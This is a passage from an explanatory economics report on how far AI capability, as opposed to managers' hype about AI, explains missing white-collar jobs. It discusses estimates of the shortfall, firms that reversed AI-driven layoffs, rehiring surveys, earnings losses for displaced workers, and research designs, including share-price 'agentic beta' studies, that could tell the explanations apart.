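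The estimated job shortfall depends heavily on which years set the trend it is measured against. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put the shortfall at 2.3 million in February. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, estimates about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*.

| Estimate | Years that set the expected path | Missing jobs |
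|---|---|---|
| Levanon | 2015–2019 | about 3 million |
| Axios | 2010–2019 | 2.3 million |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | 2005–2019 | 1.5 million |

The estimates may not cover exactly the same industries, but the pattern makes sense. The period from 2005 includes the financial crisis, when employers cut many jobs, so a trend based on it predicts fewer jobs than one based on the good years just before the pandemic. The choice of years can double the estimate of missing jobs without adding any evidence about AI.

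Economists had a similar argument after the pandemic, when total US employment was more than five million jobs below its earlier trend. *"Missing" Workers and "Missing" Jobs Since the Pandemic* (2022), a Chicago Fed working paper, argues that this shortfall was overstated because the trend unrealistically assumed that the conditions that had helped job growth before the pandemic would last. The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs has the same weakness. The shortfall disappears if trend growth in white-collar employment after 2019 was about two thirds of a percentage point a year lower than the estimate assumes.

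Counting actual jobs avoids this problem. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Such a decline is unusual outside a recession. But firms were still reversing their pandemic hiring in 2023, and the researchers say that this and higher interest rates may explain part of the shortfall.

They also found that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. That difference points more specifically to AI. The New York Fed saw no such shift towards senior jobs, but its figures stop in 2025, before the latest agents came out, and it compared occupations instead of industries. The change may therefore be recent, although one year of figures isn't enough to establish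 that.

Nobody has measured how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI. If AI's share were the same as Copilot's share of the fall in technical hiring, between 10% and 51%, AI would account for between 150,000 and about 765,000 of them. The lower half of that range seems more likely for the period up to 2025, because AI spread faster in programming than in most office work and the New York Fed found little change in adverts for junior jobs. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the share may now be higher. But even at the top of the range, about half of the missing jobs would be due to other causes or to a projection of white-collar employment that was too high.

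## Do the jobs come back if the expectations prove wrong?

Some of the missing jobs may have disappeared because managers expected too much of AI. An optimist could accept this and still expect the harm to workers to be brief. On this view, a firm that drops people whose work the software can't do will have angry customers or faulty products, and will eventually have to hire again.

### Firms that changed their minds

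Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known example. In 2024 it introduced an AI assistant for customer service. OpenAI reported that in the assistant's first month it held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. But if these were the easiest chats, the assistant did less than two thirds of the work.

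Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that relying on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far, according to Bussewitz's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (2026). But Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) reports that Klarna told Fortune it had directly hired only a "small number" of skilled people. By then its workforce had shrunk from 5,500 to 3,400, according to Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026).

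Siemiatkowski stopped hiring except in engineering in late 2023, so Klarna may have shrunk largely by not replacing people who left. The common account of mass layoffs at Klarna is misleading. Shibu reported in Entrepreneur that the company laid off 700 people in 2022, but Klarna said those layoffs had no connection with the assistant.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia fully reversed its cuts within weeks. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. Staff told their union that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the Finance Sector Union's member notice *WIN*.

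In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It admitted in a statement to Human Resources Director (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that the roles "were not redundant". The 45 people could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. The union's challenge probably sped up the reversal, and most people who lose their jobs to a bad forecast have no such help. The bank had also misjudged demand, as managers hadn't expected the rise in calls to last for months.

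In June 2026 Ford admitted a similar mistake. Charles Poon, its head of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce high-quality vehicles. Experienced engineers had left before passing on what they knew. Ford rehired, newly hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers (Stan, 2026, *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*). This took place over three years (Cabili, 2026, *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails*). Poon was vague about why the original engineers left, so we can't treat the 350 as people who lost their jobs to AI and got them back.

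Ford's experience is better evidence that losing expertise is expensive. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, says lower warranty and recall costs have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. In a year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality.

Some firms say their cuts worked. In 2025 the software company Salesforce said it had reduced its customer service staff from 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents now handled half of customer interactions. SHRM, a human resources association, reported that support costs had fallen 17% since early that year. If both figures cover the same period, Salesforce cut 44% of the staff but only 17% of the costs, so it spent much of what it saved on pay on something else. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it has a reason to advertise its success. But a firm that saves even 17% has no obvious reason to rehire.

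### How many cuts have firms reversed?

Nobody knows whether the jobs come back. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that sells tests for assessing staff, told Bussewitz that firms don't always publicise their reversals, partly because shareholders may have liked the cuts. The available figures come mostly from companies that sell recruitment or personnel services, including the staffing firm Robert Half, which published *Navigating the AI era*. People Matters cites an analysis by Visier, which makes workforce analysis software. The research firms Gartner and Forrester have also published forecasts. Tilo (2026) reports Gartner's in *AI rebounding will cost more*, and Stan (2026) reports Forrester's in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*.

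| Source | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | US firms that cut positions after adopting AI and later added them back | 32% |
| Careerminds | Firms with AI layoffs that rehired for more than half of the roles | 35.6% |
| Visier | Laid-off workers, whatever the reason, whom their old employer usually rehires | 5.3% |
| Gartner's forecast | Workers replaced by AI whom employers will rehire by 2029 | 30% |
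| Forrester's forecast | Layoffs attributed to AI that employers will reverse | 50% |

Careerminds, which helps laid-off people find work, surveyed 600 human resources staff in February 2026. Besides the 35.6% in the table, another 32.7% said their firms had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles they had cut. If the remaining firms rehired for less than a quarter, the average firm restored between 26% and 60% of its cut roles. If the respondents are representative, that would be a large correction.

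But restoring a role doesn't mean rehiring the person who held it. A call centre that dismisses 20 agents and later hires 10 new people has restored half the jobs without rehiring anyone it dismissed. Visier counts rehired people rather than restored roles, and its figure is much lower, although the rate rose sharply in 2025.

SHL surveyed 1,029 employed Americans, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), and 19.1% said that their employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them to come back. If that share held for all employed Americans, it would be about 31 million people. In Dixon's survey, only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI at all, so SHL's figure is almost certainly far too high.

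Some rehiring also has little to do with AI falling short of expectations. Among the American managers in Robert Half's survey who had restored positions, 39% cited higher business demand, while 40% said the job needed organisational knowledge that AI couldn't replace. Canadian managers gave similar reasons, and a third also mentioned burnout or strain among the remaining staff, according to Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*.

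### Why a firm may live with its mistake

In a 2025 survey by the software company Orgvue, 39% of business leaders had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of those said it was the wrong decision, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Forrester's claim that 55% of employers regret AI layoffs may come from the same survey. But rehiring isn't always worthwhile, even for employers who regret their cuts.

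A firm that replaces a $50,000-a-year worker with a $10,000-a-year tool loses $5,000 a year if checking and repairs cost $45,000. If recruiting and training a new person costs $12,000, rehiring takes nearly two and a half years to pay off, so a manager who expects a better tool within two years will keep the bad one. If the firm were losing $20,000 a year, rehiring would pay off in about seven months. Competition should therefore correct the worst mistakes fairly quickly but leave many of the smaller ones in place.

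Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025 and found that companies with high returns from automation had cut staff about as often as those with modest gains or losses. This also weakens the optimist's argument, which depends on firms that cut too far doing noticeably worse.

One reason may be that the cuts were small. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Gartner's Helen Poitevin, who described them as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". Some of the cuts may also have had causes other than automation, and the survey came before the large improvements in AI agents during 2026.

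Careerminds found more direct evidence of losses. Of the firms it surveyed, 31% spent more on restoring roles than they had saved by cutting them, 42% broke even and 27% saved money overall. Careerminds sells planning tools that it says would prevent such mistakes, so these figures need independent confirmation.

Firms can also escape the consequences of a mistaken cut if their rivals make the same one. A bank that cuts its phone staff and leaves callers waiting 40 minutes will lose some customers to other banks, unless those banks have done the same and customers would gain nothing by moving. Managers are also less likely to lose their jobs over a mistake that everyone else made. No researcher seems to have measured how often this happens with AI, and Ford's climb in the quality rankings suggests that competition still rewards firms that fix their mistakes.

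Managers don't seem to make more cautious forecasts after earlier ones prove wrong. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount. A year later, only 14% said this had happened, yet 39% expected reductions over the following year, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Higher expectations may be reasonable, since AI had improved in the meantime. The gap between 32% and 14% suggests that many mistaken forecasts never led to job losses.

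### What workers don't get back

A firm that resumes hiring in 2028 will probably choose a new graduate over the person it turned away in 2025, who may have spent those three years in a worse job. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) measured the earnings losses of Canadian men who left college in bad years. A typical recession, which raised unemployment by about five percentage points, cut their earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten, adding up to nearly half a year's pay.

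The damage from AI so far should be smaller. Unemployment among new American graduates has risen by 1.6 points, about a third of the rise in that study. A proportional loss would be about 3% in the first year, only part of it due to AI. But the Canadian graduates recovered mainly by moving to better employers, and Azar and colleagues found that such moves had become 29% less common in American jobs exposed to AI. If that continues, today's graduates may recover more slowly.

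Experienced workers can lose more. Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) studied American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Even those laid off when unemployment was below 6%, as it is now, lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the next two decades. Some of their skills and seniority were worth little to a new employer.

The jobs that do come back may pay less. Forrester expects employers to refill them abroad or at much lower wages, while Gartner expects rehiring to cost employers more. Both could be right. If an agent who used to earn $50,000 returns through an agency that pays $45,000 and charges the call centre $56,000, the employer pays more and the worker earns less. In SHL's survey, 51% of returning workers wanted a substantial raise, but what people want is a poor guide to what they get, and nobody has yet measured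 what rehired workers are paid.

Lost training takes even longer to replace. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* warns that firms are investing less in the entry-level jobs that develop their future staff. Suppose an occupation that normally takes on 25 beginners a year takes only 20 for four years, then returns to 25. Ten years later it will have 80 people from those four years instead of 100, and hiring more beginners then won't produce someone with ten years' experience. The shortage would let the 80 ask for more pay, but it wouldn't help the 20 whom firms never trained. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, today's shortage would be worse.

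Ma and colleagues found that layoffs blamed on AI turn the remaining staff against it, so firms may also find AI harder to use after mistaken job cuts.

### When the tool catches up

A forecast can also be wrong when a manager acts on it and come true later. In the example above, suppose that after two years a better model halves the cost of checking from $45,000 to $22,500. The tool and the checking now cost $32,500 a year together, which saves the firm $17,500 a year. By the end of the third year, the firm has more than recovered the $10,000 it lost in the first two, and it has no reason to rehire.

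If the manager had waited two years, they would have avoided that $10,000 loss, and the worker would have earned another $100,000 in the job. Hype therefore cost the worker $100,000, minus whatever they earned elsewhere. After those two years, the worker would have lost the job anyway, because the tool could do the work by then. Someone who looked at the firm only in the third year would see a tool that works and conclude that the manager had been right all along.

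In 2026, there are signs that AI could improve enough to keep some jobs from coming back. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help doubled between March and October, and today's models might make Klarna's 2024 claim much easier to meet. Ford's returning engineers are rebuilding its AI tools to catch defects before parts reach the assembly line. If they succeed, the company may need fewer engineers like them.

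Gartner expects businesses that run largely on AI agents to create more jobs than they remove by 2028 or 2029. It reasons that an ageing population and customers who want to deal with people will keep human workers in demand. This is only a forecast, and workers who lose their jobs in the meantime may not get the new ones.

In the Robert Half survey, 38% of the managers who had restored positions did so because the work needed more human oversight and quality control than they expected. Those jobs are the most exposed if AI models improve, so some people could lose the same job to AI twice. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, advises anyone invited back by a former employer to seek a one-year renewable contract with a payout if the firm ends it early.

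## What evidence would separate an effect of hype from an effect of capability?

Once AI can do the work that managers predicted it would, a firm that cut staff too early can look the same as one that waited. To tell them apart, researchers need to know when each firm cut jobs, when it started using AI and what its managers believed at the time.

Hiring or pay may fall because AI is doing the work, because employers expect that it will, or because they are using it as a threat in pay talks. Employers may also blame AI for cuts that have another cause.

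### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the call centre's 100 agents answer 1,000 calls a day, or 10 each, and the centre then shrinks to 90 agents. If a chatbot has taken over a tenth of the calls, the centre still answers all 1,000, and output per agent, counting the chatbot's calls, rises to 11.1. If the manager stopped hiring because they expected a chatbot, the 90 agents answer 900 calls and 100 callers give up. If the centre lost a client, calls had already fallen to 900, so each agent answered nine before the cut and ten after it. A manager who only uses the chatbot as a threat keeps all 100 agents and pays them less for the same 1,000 calls.

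| Explanation | Timing of cuts | Output per worker | Pay | Reversals | Firms and tasks hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | After the firm starts using the tool | Rises, though barely with so-so automation | Falls for people whose tasks the tool does, and may rise for others | Rare | Firms that use AI, in tasks it does reliably |
| AI is expected to do the work | Before the tool works, or without any purchase | Little change, unless the remaining staff work harder | Falls mainly for people looking for jobs | More common, if the forecast fails | Firms whose managers expect a lot, in jobs that need long training |
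| AI is a bargaining threat | Few or no cuts, and hiring may rise | No change | Falls, even at firms without the tool | Pay recovers if workers' alternatives improve | Workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, in tasks AI could plausibly do |
| AI is only a label | After sales fall or costs rise, whatever software the firm has | Often falls before the cuts, then recovers | Weak across the firm | Jobs return when business picks up | Firms in difficulty, including in tasks AI can't do |

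A poor tool makes the first two rows hard to tell apart. If the centre has to employ nine people to correct the chatbot's answers, the 1,000 calls take 99 people, and output per worker rises only to 10.1. Researchers would then need to look at timing and at whether callers still got through. Whether a firm reverses a cut is weak evidence by itself, because keeping a mistaken cut may be cheaper than undoing it.

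### Why exposure can't tell them apart

All four explanations predict that occupations exposed to AI will do worse than others. An AI tool can replace people only in tasks it can do, and managers expect it to replace people in those same tasks. Threats and excuses that mention AI are also more believable in exposed occupations.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, looks at new graduates whose degrees lead to jobs exposed to AI. Among the most exposed, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. AI may have been doing the work that firms used to give beginners, or firms may have stopped training beginners because they expected AI to do that work. Frightened graduates may have accepted lower offers, or the sectors that usually hire them may have been in a slump.

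*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that exposure scores also ignore wages, prices and the cost of changing how a firm works. The scores therefore can't show how likely a firm is to adopt AI. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), the share of workers using generative AI at work ranged from 5% to 87% across 143 occupations.

Scores based on chatbot logs, like the one Edlich and Slok used, have another weakness. Each chatbot's users come from a different mix of occupations, and *Who Uses AI?* (2026) shows that estimated effects on jobs can change with the choice of chatbot. Researchers can correct for this mix, but the logs still don't show how much of a person's working time AI takes over or what the employer does when a task becomes cheaper.

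A slump can also be mistaken for displacement by AI. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that one that hits exposed occupations harder can produce the same statistical pattern, even after controlling for each country's overall conditions in each year.

### An invented example with four groups

To separate the effect of believing in AI from the effect of using it, researchers could sort firms by both. In this invented example, each number is the drop in hiring over two years.

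| | Managers expect little from AI | Managers expect a lot from AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm doesn't use AI** | 10% | 18% |
| **Firm uses AI** | 15% | 25% |

Hiring fell by 10% at firms that neither use AI nor expect much of it, so 10 points come from a shock common to all firms, such as higher interest rates. Firms that expect a lot of AI but don't use it cut hiring by another 8 points, and firms that use it but don't expect much cut hiring by another 5. If these effects added up, hiring at firms that both use AI and expect a lot of it would have fallen by 10 + 8 + 5 = 23%. It fell by 25%, and the extra 2 points are an interaction between use and expectations. For example, a manager who has seen the tool work may act on a forecast sooner.

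A study that compared only users with non-users would overstate the effect of use. If 80% of users and 20% of non-users expect a lot from AI, hiring falls by an average of 23% among users (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 15) and 11.6% among non-users (0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 10). The gap is 11.4 points, more than twice the 5 points that come from use alone.

Even the full table doesn't separate hype from capability. Some of the 8 points may come from sound forecasts. A firm that bought a useless tool and cut hiring anyway would add to the 5 points. Researchers would also have to check each forecast against the evidence available when the manager made it, and measure how much work the tool did.

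### Why real firms would be harder to sort

In real data, the common shock would not be equally large in all four groups. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* found that managers at firms with falling revenue are more likely to expect AI to reduce hiring. If the firms with high expectations in the example would have cut hiring by 15% without AI, the effect of expectation shrinks from 8 points to 3. Firm size matters too. In the same survey, 43% of large German firms in information-heavy services expected to hire fewer beginners, compared with 31% of all firms, and large firms differ from small ones in many other ways.

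Belief in AI can also delay its use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can install AI now or wait for a better version. Suppose a tool costs 30 to install, brings in 20 a year and can't be upgraded. Over two years it earns 10. Waiting a year for a tool that brings in 40 at the same price also earns 10, but a manager who expects next year's tool to bring in 50 would expect to earn 20 by waiting. The managers who expect the most from AI may therefore buy nothing this year and still leave posts empty. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the effect of use, the opposite of the error in the example.

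AI at one firm can also affect jobs and pay at others. If firms that use AI win customers from those that don't, some of the 10% fall in the first group is due to AI at their rivals. Raymond and Dillon note that fewer job adverts may weaken the bargaining position of people who already have jobs, so Copilot could hold down programmers' pay at firms that never bought it.

Sorting firms by AI use is difficult. Goldschlag (2026) points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that people may not know that the software they use contains AI. The results also depend on how surveys define use. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any business function, instead of only in producing goods and services, and the share saying yes rose from 10% to 17%.

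Small effects would be hard to detect. If each of the four averages had a margin of error of 2 points, the estimates for use and expectation would have margins of about 2.8 points, and the interaction would have a margin of 4. Researchers could detect the 8-point and 5-point effects, but not the 2-point interaction.

### Three ways to do it better

One approach is to use outside events that determine when firms get a tool. Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews. Firms still waiting for a review had read the same news about AI as the others, so comparing the two groups removes the effect of any beliefs they shared. The remaining difference reflects use of the tool and whatever managers came to believe after buying it. The review *AI and jobs* also discusses Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which took away access without giving managers much reason to change their long-term forecasts.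 But the ban lasted only about a month, too short to show much about hiring.

Researchers can also change beliefs at random and see what employers do. Brüll and colleagues' experiment on German tax advisers tracked the advisers' real job adverts and found no change. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, ran a similar experiment that November with about 2,000 American and British managers. Each manager watched one of three two-minute videos, about AI's effect on productivity, its potential to displace workers or basic facts about AI companies.

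The displacement video reduced managers' hiring and staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, so about 58% of those who saw it scored below the control group's average. It reduced their intention to adopt or promote AI more, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Managers who heard that AI replaces people therefore planned less hiring and less AI use than the control group, instead of replacing workers with AI. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers were already optimistic.

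This is some evidence that belief alone can reduce planned hiring. But the managers answered right after watching the video, and nobody checked whether they later hired fewer people. Merritt and colleagues could explain the fall in enthusiasm for AI through managers' views of its benefits and risks, but could not explain the fall in staffing plans this way. The video was about job losses and may simply have made the managers cautious.

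A stronger experiment would track large employers' payroll records for two or three years. Researchers could randomly show some employers the more optimistic of two real expert forecasts and others the more cautious one, then give a random half of each group early access to an AI tool. Each of the four cells in the invented example would then contain firms that otherwise differ only by chance.

A third approach is to study hiring after new AI models are released. A release can change what managers believe within days, while a firm may need months to put the model to work. An immediate drop in hiring would therefore point to belief, and a drop that grows as firms use the model more would point to capability. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies similar reasoning to share prices, treating public news about AI agents as a shock to investors' beliefs. But a good new model makes higher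 expectations reasonable, so an immediate drop would not necessarily be an effect of hype. Releases would be more informative if companies announced models long before customers could use them, or if a model impressed people at launch and then performed poorly at work.

### Can share prices reveal the answer?

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to use a release in this way. The researchers started with data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and counted tokens as agentic when the model's response ended by calling other software, for example to run code or search a database.

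They then looked at how each listed American company's shares moved over 26 weeks. A company got a high "agentic beta" if its shares tended to do better than expected from the overall market's movement in weeks when agent use grew quickly, and a low one if they tended to do worse. A company can have a high beta without using agents if investors think it will benefit when agents spread.

Borri and colleagues then compared these betas with 34.8 million job adverts from 1,784 companies. A company with a beta one standard deviation higher advertised 2.1% fewer jobs over the next six months than it otherwise would have, and 3.2% fewer over nine. They also held each company's beta at its value just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, on 29 September 2025. After the release, companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower advert growth over six months. This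 comparison assumes that high-beta and low-beta companies would otherwise have moved in parallel, and the two groups showed no clear gap in the months before the release.

Borri and colleagues tested three published exposure scores and found no clear relationship with companies' later job adverts after allowing for industry and company characteristics. Share prices evidently contain information that exposure scores miss, but it could be about either belief in AI or AI's capability.

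The timing fits an effect of belief somewhat better than an effect of capability. The gap in job adverts between companies one standard deviation apart was about 7.6% in January 2026, when agents accounted for 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. By June, agents accounted for 64% and used about thirteen times as many tokens, but the gap was about 5.4%. If companies were cutting jobs as agents took over the work, we might expect the gap to have widened. However, monthly estimates are noisy, and OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately software developers, so its growth may not reflect what these companies were doing.

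The affected companies and jobs also don't seem to be the ones where a coding agent would replace workers first. The estimated effect was close to zero in technology and telecoms, and 6.7% in health care. It was about as large for production and transport jobs (2.8%) as for sales and office jobs (2.7%). These estimates are less certain than the overall one, and technology companies' shares may rise with agent use because they sell AI. Still, a tool that writes code can't have taken over much warehouse work by early 2026. Expectations could explain a broad slowdown in hiring, but so could some other difference between these companies.

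Other results fit both hype and capability. When Borri and colleagues also allowed for companies' exposure to AI use in general, growth in non-senior adverts was 4.5% lower, with no clear change for senior ones. Firms that bought Copilot cut junior hiring too, but a manager who only expects AI to improve also has most reason to stop training beginners. Adverts that expected applicants to use AI tools hardly fell, which could mean that these workers are more productive or that companies are preparing for changes that haven't happened yet.

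Advertised pay didn't fall, which seems to count against a bargaining threat and contrasts with the lower advertised pay that Azar and colleagues found in exposed jobs. But Borri and colleagues averaged pay over all of a company's adverts, so a change in the mix of jobs can hide a pay cut. If a company advertises ten jobs at $50,000 and ten at $100,000, the average is $75,000. If it then drops five of the junior adverts and cuts pay on the rest by 5%, the average rises to about $79,200.

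To check their betas, Borri and colleagues searched companies' regulatory filings and calls with investors. In any six-month period, about 5.5% of companies mentioned AI agents in their filings, and companies with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to do so. High-beta companies were also more likely to describe using or deploying AI. They excluded forward-looking statements from the filings, which helps, but a company caught up in hype would also talk more about AI, and the check doesn't measure how much work agents did.

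Three of the same researchers tested for hype more directly in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). They found that companies whose shares moved most closely with overall AI use later outperformed those whose shares moved least closely with it by about 0.6% a week. The gap remained after they allowed for returns on technology shares and for Google searches about AI, which makes a general craze for technology shares an unlikely explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern could come from investors revising their expectations about whose profits AI will raise or displace, and it doesn't show that investors were right about particular companies.

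The agentic beta is best understood as a measure of investors' beliefs about how a real and growing technology will affect each company. Those beliefs predicted which companies would advertise fewer jobs. Investors may have correctly foreseen that agents would do the work, or only that managers would believe this. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need data on each company's use of agents and its output per worker, neither of which the study measures directly.

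### The missing data

Many of the necessary records exist, but separately. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about both AI use and expected job changes. The Atlanta Fed (2026) asks firms what they spend on AI and how they expect it to affect hiring over the next 12 months, separately for workers with and without college degrees. Firms reported spending $1,358 per employee in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. The payroll company ADP processes pay for one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), but payroll records don't include managers' expectations. Linking firms' survey answers to their payroll records would be a good start on the four-group table.

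The government's surveys of firms are either slow or have low response rates. Goldschlag notes that the Census Bureau's large annual survey doesn't ask about AI every year, and that its results for 2020 to 2022 came out only in autumn 2024. The bureau's fortnightly survey is much faster, but only 10% to 15% of firms respond. Asking firms to judge AI's effect on their own staffing will also become less useful with time, because a firm that has reorganised its departments around AI can't easily tell which job losses came from the software and which from the reorganisation.

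Official forms are not much better evidence of what causes layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing notice of large layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Some may have had nothing to report, but companies also have different reasons to mention AI to investors than to a state labour department.

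The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would provide more data by requiring listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also report posts they had decided not to refill, which layoff counts miss. But the bill counts only layoffs and unfilled posts "substantially due to the replacement or automation" of the work, so a company that stopped hiring because of what it expected AI to do next year could truthfully report none. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

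Such reports would be far more useful if they also included when the company began using AI for the work and how much of that work it expects AI to do a year later. Managers need to give the forecast before the outcome is known. Researchers can recover old payroll records years later, but a manager asked in 2029 what they expected in 2026 will already know whether the tool worked, and that could affect their answer.
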